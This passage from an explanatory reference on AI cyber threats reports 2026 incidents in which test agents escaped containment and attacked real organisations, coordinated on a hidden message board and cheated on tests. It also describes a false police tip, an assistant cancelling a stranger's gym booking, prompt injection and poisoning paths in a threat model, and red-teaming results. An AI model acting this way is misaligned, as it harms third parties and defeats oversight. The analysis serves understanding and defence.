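| AI helps criminals with tasks such as running social media bots | 4 | A loss that would not have occurred without the help |
| AI makes intrusions cheaper or faster | 4 | A count of the additional victims and their losses |
| An agent runs much of an intrusion | 4, based on the reports of Anthropic and the NCSC | A loss traced to the agent's work |
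| An agent breaks into a well-secured network without human help | 2 | A successful authorised test on a real company's network |
| Fraudsters fake a video call to obtain a payment | 5 | – |

### From "nothing new" to "no greater danger"

The danger from cyberattacks can grow even if, as the NCSC states, attackers are exploiting nothing new. On Florêncio and Herley's reasoning about profit, many known weaknesses were safe only as long as exploiting them was unprofitable. If an agent does the work for a few dollars, exploiting an old weakness can become profitable.

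Suppose 2% of companies have left a password in a public file, and a gang can earn $10,000 from each such company it finds. Checking a company by hand takes ten hours of work at $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost of checking 1,000 companies | Takings from 20 victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $500,000 | $200,000 | −$300,000 |
| With an agent, at $5 per company | $5,000 | $200,000 | $195,000 |

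The agent leads to 20 victims where there would otherwise be none, because a sensible gang wouldn't attempt this by hand. The password, the method of finding it and the harm to each victim would be the same without the agent.

Speed can have a similar effect. If a company takes 30 days to install a security fix and attackers need 45 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 28 days, even though it installs the fix as quickly as before.

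Cheaper attacks don't necessarily lead to proportionally more harm either, because breaking in may not be what limits a gang. Hughes and colleagues argue that in much of cybercrime, administration, customer management and getting the money out are larger obstacles than writing code. A gang that can break into the systems of 20 victims a month but launder the proceeds from only four may have little use for the other 16. Criminals also compete for the same victims, which limits how far a profitable method can spread.

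Defenders can use the same models. In a government project called DROMOS, AI found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical, in British government systems. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control their networks and can change them. But one of its senior officials, Dave Chismon, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, since automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to run unsupervised. Both expectations may be right if companies get through the short term without serious damage.

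The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so companies don't have to wait for a new invention to defend against the known weaknesses. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that none of the NCSC's advice after the December test was new. The agency still considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

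## Intrusions by AI agents that no one told to attack

In each of the attacks described so far, a person wanted the harm, even when an agent carried out most of the attack. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed cases in which no one wanted harm. An agent took unauthorised action against a system to finish its assigned task, with no outside attacker and no instruction to target that system. In most of these cases, testers had told the agent to hack something, meaning a simulated target, but it attacked a real one.

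### Who chose the unauthorised step?

In the opening section's example, an agent used a password from an old file to enter a locked database. Small changes to the story that alter who chose the unauthorised step would make it a different kind of case.

| What happened | Who chose the step | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent came across the password and used it unprompted | The model | Unprompted intrusion |
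| A stranger had planted a line in the file telling agents to log in and copy the customer list | The stranger | Prompt injection |
| An employee without permission told the agent to get into the database | The employee | Misuse |
| The agent asked only for figures it was allowed to see, and a faulty access check also returned everyone's salary | Nobody | Ordinary software fault |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

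The largest known case began as a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the activity came from an internal research model. Each agent had a puzzle to solve on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Agents got past the restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board and went online to look for the answers. One possible source was Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models.

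From 11 July 2026, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They gained full control of one, obtained some private data and collected credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

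Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July its staff connected the two. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't understand what this meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. Agents soon set up another board. OpenAI had not run its automated monitor of models' written reasoning on these tests. It later found that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

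Much of this seems to have happened because of the hardest tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the secret answer through cheating, but they kept going because some had read online that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

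In one episode that doesn't fit the table above, an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. This works like a prompt injection, except that no person wrote the message.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases of Claude models entering real organisations' systems. Anthropic missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which it found in August and disclosed in September. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

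In all four cases, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | The computing budget ran out |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | None of its four runs stopped because the target was real |
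| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | The public registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Victims' reports would therefore have been a poor way to find out how often such intrusions happen.

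### A false murder tip and a gym booking

Some unauthorised actions involve no break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unauthorised action that Claude took on the live internet. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

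The best-known case occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

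The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic says the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. That is fair for the police tip, since anyone could use the form and no secrets leaked. But the impact was small partly because the site treated the tip as spam. If a detective had received it, it could have wasted hours of work or thrown suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

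Similar things can happen in ordinary use. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* recounts a case that ABC News reported in August. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI assistant whether it could move him up. Without being told to, the assistant cancelled the reservation of the person at the top, and the man moved up to third. The security firm Aikido later built a simulated gym and had ten conversations with an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. In nine, the assistant used a weakness to book further ahead than the website allowed.

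### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission used the EU's AI Act to respond to the summer's break-ins. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

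*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that formal cases could open in December or slip into January. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

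The law may not apply. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches, and some argue that an exemption for research covers such tests. The inquiries show that officials are concerned, but they don't confirm what the agents did. They could still produce valuable evidence, because most of the public record comes from the companies whose models were involved.

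### Escape from control, or badly contained tests?

OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make a loss of control possible. Much of its account supports this. The agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tested beforehand, and they shared their discoveries with each other without permission. Some continued the attack after writing that it was probably unauthorised.

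Others see these intrusions as badly contained tests. The testers had told the models to hack and had switched off the usual safeguards. In Claude's four cases, they had also given the model false information about its surroundings. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* says, "The cause was not a model deciding to break out". OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the conditions mattered a great deal. Using the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

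If poor containment explained everything, a model would stop once it had good evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic at first leaned towards this explanation and described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It revised that view in September, partly because of an experiment. It restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and changed the evidence the model received. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

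The same method cast doubt on the most reassuring of the four cases. The internal research model had stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it continued the attack.

A British test suggests that different models behave differently under the same poor containment. In late July, the AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other six models together did so in one of 79 runs, or about 1%.

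In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get its code into a public software project as part of an attack, but the project's maintainer rejected it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute discovered the activity through unusual network traffic and found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

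Saying that the models escaped is an overstatement if it means they were pursuing freedom or power for themselves. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents were mostly looking for test answers. The closest they came to a wider aim was when some stopped working on their own puzzles to collect access and credentials for the group. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part.

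The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations. Poor containment let the agents reach outsiders, while the models' own tendencies affected whether they attacked once they could. Better isolation would probably have prevented Claude's four break-ins, as Anthropic believes. It wouldn't have helped the gym member, because an assistant that books classes has to be online.

### What the incidents refute

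In March 2026 Hughes and colleagues, whose study found that AI had done little to disrupt low-level cybercrime, described scenarios where an AI system improves itself, breaks out of containment and takes control of physical systems, money and computing power as "effectively science fiction". They saw little indication that current language models were heading towards this. The incidents match some parts of that description.

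| Part of the scenario | What the disclosures report |
|---|---|
| Breaking out of containment | It happened at OpenAI |
| Connecting to the wider internet | It happened at OpenAI, and by mistake in Anthropic's tests |
| Taking control of computing power | Agents temporarily held administrator access at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Taking control of money | Mythos 5 tried to obtain funds to pay for a phone number and failed |
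| Taking control of physical systems | No case |
| Improving itself and gaining control over the world | No case |

Anyone who still uses the phrase to mean that an AI system can't break out of containment is wrong. The incidents don't refute the remark as a description of the full scenario, which remains hypothetical. The statement that there was little indication of such a path was based on the evidence in March and is much harder to defend now. When the study appeared, the early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems in January, but nobody had noticed. The incidents don't affect the study's findings about criminals, since no criminal took part in them.

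### Unprompted intrusions on the five levels

The intrusion at Hugging Face is clearly at level 4, because the company had not agreed to a test. Anthropic's figures, such as the 15 systems that installed the malicious package, measure how far an intrusion spread but not how much it harmed the victims.

| Variant | Level | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks out of an isolated test and enters another organisation's systems | 4 | A count of what the victims lost |
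| An agent enters outside systems through a connection left open by mistake | 4 | The same |
| A user's assistant takes unauthorised action during an everyday task | 4 | A confirmed loss, such as a class that the gym member missed |
| An AI system takes lasting control of infrastructure for goals of its own | 1 | A successful trial in a laboratory |

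## How claims about AI threats become exaggerated

A claim about a threat is overstated if it is stronger than the evidence behind it, even if it later proves true. For example, anyone who claimed in March 2026 that an AI model had already broken into outsiders' systems would have been right only by luck, because nobody had yet noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so that January. Reassurances can be overstated in the same way.

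### Eight gangs and 2,272 attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the company Safe Security released the working paper in April 2025.

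Siegel and colleagues got the 80% figure by labelling eight gangs as AI users and counting every attack by those gangs, not by finding AI in the individual attacks.

| Gang | Attacks | Source cited for the gang |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page warning that Akira was "poised" to use AI in 2025 |
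| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's article on detecting the gang |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one victim |
| Funksec | 74 | Security company's report titled "AI-powered ransomware" |
| Total | 2,272 | |

They then divided 2,272 by 2,811, which they gave as the number of recorded attacks, and got 80.83%.

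Attribution by association is an error that exaggerates AI threats. If a gang carries out 100 attacks and uses a chatbot in only one of them, this method counts all 100 as AI-driven.

There was also little evidence that most of the gangs used AI. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the cited CISA advisories mention AI. Those advisories are the sources for four gangs with 1,707 attacks, three-quarters of the 2,272. Akira's source is a prediction about the following year. Only Funksec's source has a title that describes the gang as already powered by AI, and Funksec accounts for 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks.

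The total is doubtful too. A later table in the paper lists ten gangs, whose attacks in 2024 alone add up to exactly 2,811. Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199, are missing from the list of eight. The 80.83% therefore appears to be eight gangs' share of the attacks by ten gangs, with all other ransomware left out. The later table's heading labels all ten gangs "AI associated", and counting all ten by the same method would have given 100%.

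Security researchers noticed other problems. Gooding reports that the paper gave no definition of "AI-enabled" and listed Emotet, a criminal network that authorities had dismantled years earlier. According to the paper, the gang REvil used AI to set its ransom demands, but Kevin Beaumont objected that REvil was operating before the generative AI boom. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

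Safe Security had a commercial interest in the result because it sells an AI-driven product for assessing cyber risk, and the paper urged executives to embrace AI in managing that risk. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sat on a board at the company. The paper's number is wrong because of the arithmetic, not because of this commercial interest.

The claim also became stronger as it was repeated, starting within the paper. One passage attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while the summary describes them as driven by AI. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) then stated that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". In September, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

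MIT took the paper offline at the end of October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies can prepare. These points are reasonable, but if there is still no way to measure AI use, the paper can't have measured it to two decimal places. Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* notes that MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from its article about AI attacks. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* observes that TechRadar reported the withdrawal without mentioning or updating its earlier article, which had repeated the figure.

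Such coverage can influence survey answers. Gooding describes a poll of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The poll measures what the leaders fear, and some of them may have been reacting to headlines about the 80% figure. A headline that presented the poll as evidence of attacks would be relying on fears that earlier headlines may have helped create.

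### A forecast that nobody can score

In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of all cyberattacks would use data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the forecast as one of the warnings that had failed to change practitioners' priorities. Their paper is dated 29 December 2022, after the forecast had come due, and mentions only a "few recorded accounts" of machine learning systems failing under real attacks. There is no evidence that the share of cyberattacks using these methods came close to 30%.

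Nobody can strictly prove the forecast wrong either, because the result depends on what counts as a cyberattack. Suppose a company receives 10,000 spam emails in a year, 3,000 of them with hidden text to fool its filter, and also suffers ten break-ins that have nothing to do with machine learning. The share of attacks involving machine learning is about 30% if each email counts as an attack, but zero if only break-ins count.

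Checking a percentage forecast requires a definition of an attack and a source for the total, both agreed in advance. Forecasts of a single event are easier to check. For example, one confirmed case would settle the NCSC's forecast about ransomware and critical infrastructure, although people may still argue about what makes malware "AI-powered".

### A university experiment reported as an outbreak

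In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ordinary ransomware contains finished attack code, whereas PromptLock contains written instructions that it sends to a language model, and it runs the code the model writes. The code searches the computer, copies selected files and encrypts them. Because the model writes new code each time, antivirus software that looks for known code has less to recognise.

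ESET had found the files on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for scanning. It said in its announcement that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The next day, however, Witts (2025) reported in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had uncovered it "in the wild". This was true in the sense that PromptLock was found outside a laboratory, but the phrase can also mean that criminals are using a program against victims, which was not true of PromptLock.

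The PromptLock files came from New York University. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that a research team had uploaded its prototype during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the team had not clearly marked the prototype as academic work and that it did not function outside the laboratory. The team's paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), acknowledges that the prototype cannot maintain its hold on a computer, spread to others or use advanced methods of avoiding detection.

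PromptLock is therefore at level 2 on this reference's scale. It deserves attention as a laboratory result because the models correctly flagged 63% to 96% of sensitive files, depending on the type of system, and a complete run used about $0.70 worth of a commercial model's output.

ESET updated its announcement on 3 September but maintained that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, though nobody used PromptLock to extort a victim. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* attributed the "in the wild" claim to ESET, which is hard to reconcile with ESET's statement that it had seen no attacks.

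The mistake benefited the researchers. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, told CyberScoop that the "in the wild" framing had made the coverage widespread and that it was good to have people discussing defences. The prototype also got an entry in a public incident monitor, the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). According to the entry, nobody had deployed the prototype maliciously, but a person who only counted entries would miss this.

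Google's analysts have since observed attackers using similar malware that relies on language models, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Malware of this general kind is therefore at level 4, but the August headlines were still wrong about PromptLock.

### Why security advice only accumulates

Reporters could establish where PromptLock came from, but it is much harder to test a general claim that companies are insecure unless they prepare for AI ransomware. Cormac Herley explained why in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016).

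Anyone can show that a system is insecure by breaking into it. No observation can refute a claim that a system is insecure, because an attack may succeed tomorrow or may already have succeeded without anyone noticing.

Claims that a defence is necessary are also hard to refute. Suppose a consultant tells a company that it can't be secure unless it trains its spam filter to resist gradient-based attacks. To refute this, someone would have to find a company that is secure without such training. If they point to one that has gone ten years without the training or a known attack, the consultant can reply that it has been lucky. By contrast, a single successful attack refutes the claim that a defence is sufficient.

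Each new attack described in a research paper is a reason to add a defence, but a period without incidents never conclusively shows that a defence can be dropped. Advisers therefore end up recommending that companies defend against everything, which no company can afford. If an adviser calls 40 measures necessary and a company can pay for only ten, the company has no basis for choosing among them.

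Claims about amounts are more useful because testing can show them to be false. To test a claim that a new filter halves the number of phishing emails reaching staff, a company can run the old and new filters on the same mail and count how many get through each. If the new one stops only 2% more, the company can spend the money elsewhere, even though it hasn't proved that either filter is secure.

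Herley's argument doesn't show that any particular defence is useless. Counting past incidents also works poorly for new attacks, which have none, and for rare disasters, where the harm from waiting for data could exceed the expense of the defence.

### What sceptics got wrong

Beaumont criticised the MIT paper in 2025, writing that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", according to Pixel Envy. Gooding reports that he also said he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident and that others who investigate attacks agreed.

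Most of Beaumont's case still stands. He was right about the 80% figure, and right that investigators were mainly tracing break-ins to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Gooding cites two large reports from 2025 that support Beaumont. Verizon found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches but no evidence that AI was orchestrating it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, described criminals using AI for phishing and impersonation, while AI malware was still limited to controlled demonstrations. Beaumont's advice to concentrate on passwords and known weaknesses also fits what the NCSC recommended a year later.

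But "not a thing" was too strong even then. In August 2025, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations. According to CyberScoop, the criminal used Claude to help break into networks, choose which data to steal and write the extortion demands. This was extortion over stolen data rather than ransomware that locks files, but Infosecurity Magazine described another case in which a criminal used Claude to develop and distribute several variants of ransomware with strong encryption.

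An experienced investigator could easily miss such cases. The investigator sees how the intruders got in and what they left behind, but a program that encrypts files may look much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Suppose that AI plays a part in 5% of ransomware attacks and that an investigator can recognise it in one in five of those. Only 1% of attacks will then show visible signs of AI. An investigator who handles 100 unrelated attacks has a chance of

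0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of never seeing one. If AI played a part in 80% of attacks, 16% would show visible signs, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.84¹⁰⁰, or about one in 37 million. Beaumont's experience is therefore strong evidence against the MIT figure but weak evidence that AI ransomware doesn't exist.

Some of the other evidence against the paper was poor. TechRadar and Techzine both mentioned that Google's AI search summary had contradicted the 80% figure. These summaries draw on what is already online, which by then included the critics' objections, so this was hardly an independent check.

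Dismissals of AI threats also go out of date. Beaumont may have been right about 2025, but AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026, so his remark isn't reliable evidence about the current threat.

### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and verifies who sent them. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". These descriptions could both be true if the danger is serious but not yet close, but neither notice gave enough detail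 to tell.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

By then, many people had confused the secret discoveries with a theoretical attack that Anthropic published on 30 November. That attack targets the next generation of encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Johnson (2026) describes this confusion in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*. Anyone who merged the two might conclude that today's encryption and its replacement had both failed, leaving nothing safe to switch to. But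 the companies say that the secret weaknesses do not affect the new US standards, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the algorithms in Anthropic's published research.

The best outside support comes from Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" and that it concerns algorithms currently in use. The NCSC learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but it is stronger evidence than the companies' statements alone. The British prime minister's office considered the danger neither imminent nor pervasive, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

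A valid weakness may still not make an attack practical. Suppose breaking a code takes 2¹²⁸ guesses and an attacker can make a trillion guesses a second. A weakness that cuts the work to 2¹⁰⁰ guesses would be a major discovery, but the attack would still take about 40 billion years. If it cut the work to 2⁶⁰, the attack would take 13 days. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the US government has revealed whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely.

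Secrecy about a cryptographic attack is easier to justify than the secrecy in Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, because publishing the method could help attackers. Researchers can sometimes prove that they have broken a code without explaining how, by decrypting a message someone else has prepared. But that would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it works only if the attack is already practical.

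Rumours spread in the absence of details. Johnson describes fears that somebody had badly compromised the widely used RSA or elliptic-curve encryption methods, and that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Neither the companies nor the agencies had said anything to support that timetable. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and it is unclear from the joint statement whether this mathematics is affected. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Those price movements don't show which algorithms are weak, because traders had no more information about them than anyone else.

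Outsiders can't check the reassurance either, and the companies had a reason to sound calm because they were arguing against restrictions on cryptographic research at the time. Their actions are better evidence than their statements. They have moved up their own systems' switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change that suggests they take the danger more seriously than they said.

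There is good evidence that AI helped find real weaknesses in cryptography that people use. The claim that AI has broken the internet's encryption is overstated, though secret details could still prove it right. Organisations don't need to wait for those details, because the NSA already advises them to switch to the new standards immediately.

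## Threat models, red teams and attack success rates

Herley advised preferring claims that a test can refute, such as claims about how many phishing emails a filter stops. To test an AI system this way, people attack it themselves. A threat model helps them decide beforehand which attacks are worth trying.

### A threat model for a refund agent

In research, a threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. A company protecting a product also has to map the product. Suppose a shoe shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can look up orders, read customers' photos of damaged shoes and refund up to $200 per order without approval.

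The shop's security team first lists the assets it wants to protect, which are the refund money, customers' names and addresses, and a working service. It then lists the entry points, where text or files come in from outside. Customers type in the chat window and upload photos, the courier's system supplies delivery notes, and the shop trains the agent on old chats. The likely attackers are dishonest customers, gangs with hundreds of accounts, someone looking for a former partner's new address, and an employee with access to the settings.

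The team also marks the trust boundaries, where a request passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The most important one here is between the model and the software that pays refunds, because any request from the model could be the result of something a stranger typed.

The team has no statistics on attacks yet, so it ranks the paths by how little an attacker needs and how much the shop could lose.

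| Rank | Path | What the attacker needs | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer's message persuades the agent to pay a refund that the rules forbid | An order and a chat window | $200 per order, across many accounts |
| 2 | Text hidden in a delivery note makes the agent reveal another customer's address | A way to write delivery notes | Customers' records, and possibly someone's safety |
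| 3 | An employee changes the refund rules | A staff login | Any amount, until somebody notices |
| 4 | Planted chats train the agent to pay whenever it sees a code word | Months of patience, and luck about which chats the shop keeps | $200 per order, until the shop retrains the agent |

The first and last paths both end with the software paying because the model output an instruction to pay. The shop can block both, whatever wording the attacker finds, by changing the software to pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned shoes. A person would still have to handle claims about lost parcels.

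### What STRIDE, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy add

A team that relies only on its imagination will miss threats. STRIDE, a checklist that two Microsoft engineers wrote in 1999, is named after six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team considers all six at each trust boundary. Repudiation, which is missing from the table, means that someone can deny an action because there is no proof of it. If the shop's log records only that "the agent" paid a refund, nobody can show whose message caused it. Denial of service is also missing from the table. A rival could use up the shop's budget for running the model by sending the agent a stream of long messages.

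Unlike STRIDE, which is older than language models, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes how to attack them and includes case studies. MITRE (2026) reports that one project to extend the catalogue, partly to cover agents, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and more than ten countermeasures. The shop's team can look up which techniques apply to an agent with tools and how much evidence there is for each. The team can also look for steps that many attacks share. MITRE (2026) did this by mapping attacks on the agent OpenClaw and identifying "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The shop's refund software is a similar chokepoint.

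*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy, which sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Using it would prompt the team to think about training, where the fourth path begins, as well as the chat window. According to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*, the taxonomy covers both predictive and generative AI. If the shop also uses a model to score refunds for fraud, the team has to consider adversarial examples too.

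None of the three tells the shop whether its own agent would actually fall for an attack.

### Red teaming at Microsoft

A company can test the security of a product by having a red team of authorised testers attack it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024.

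"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" presents eight lessons from Microsoft's AI red team. The team advises testers to start from the harm a product could do in use and work back to the attacks that could cause it. A model that summarises patients' records needs more attention than the same model helping with creative writing. Benchmarks measure only harms that somebody has already defined, so the team distinguishes them from red teaming, which also looks for new ones. Automation lets testers check for more risks, but the team considers human judgement crucial, and finds harms such as offensive content common but hard to measure. Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones, so testers have to examine the whole system. In one operation, the team combined several handwritten prompt injections with ordinary code to extract private user data. The last lesson is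 that securing AI systems is never complete.

The remaining lesson is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". In the team's experience, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepts images usually refused dangerous requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions on an image.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 products they broke with a simple method, so we can't put a percentage on this lesson. They also note that gradient-based attacks typically require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. If the team seldom tried such attacks, it would seldom have found that one was necessary. The lesson is still credible, because Apruzzese and colleagues found similarly simple methods, blurred and cropped logos, on real phishing pages.

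### What an attack success rate counts

A red team can stop once it has found a weakness, but researchers need a number to compare products or check whether a fix helped. They usually use the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on several choices.

An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates, which range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are based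 on attempts.

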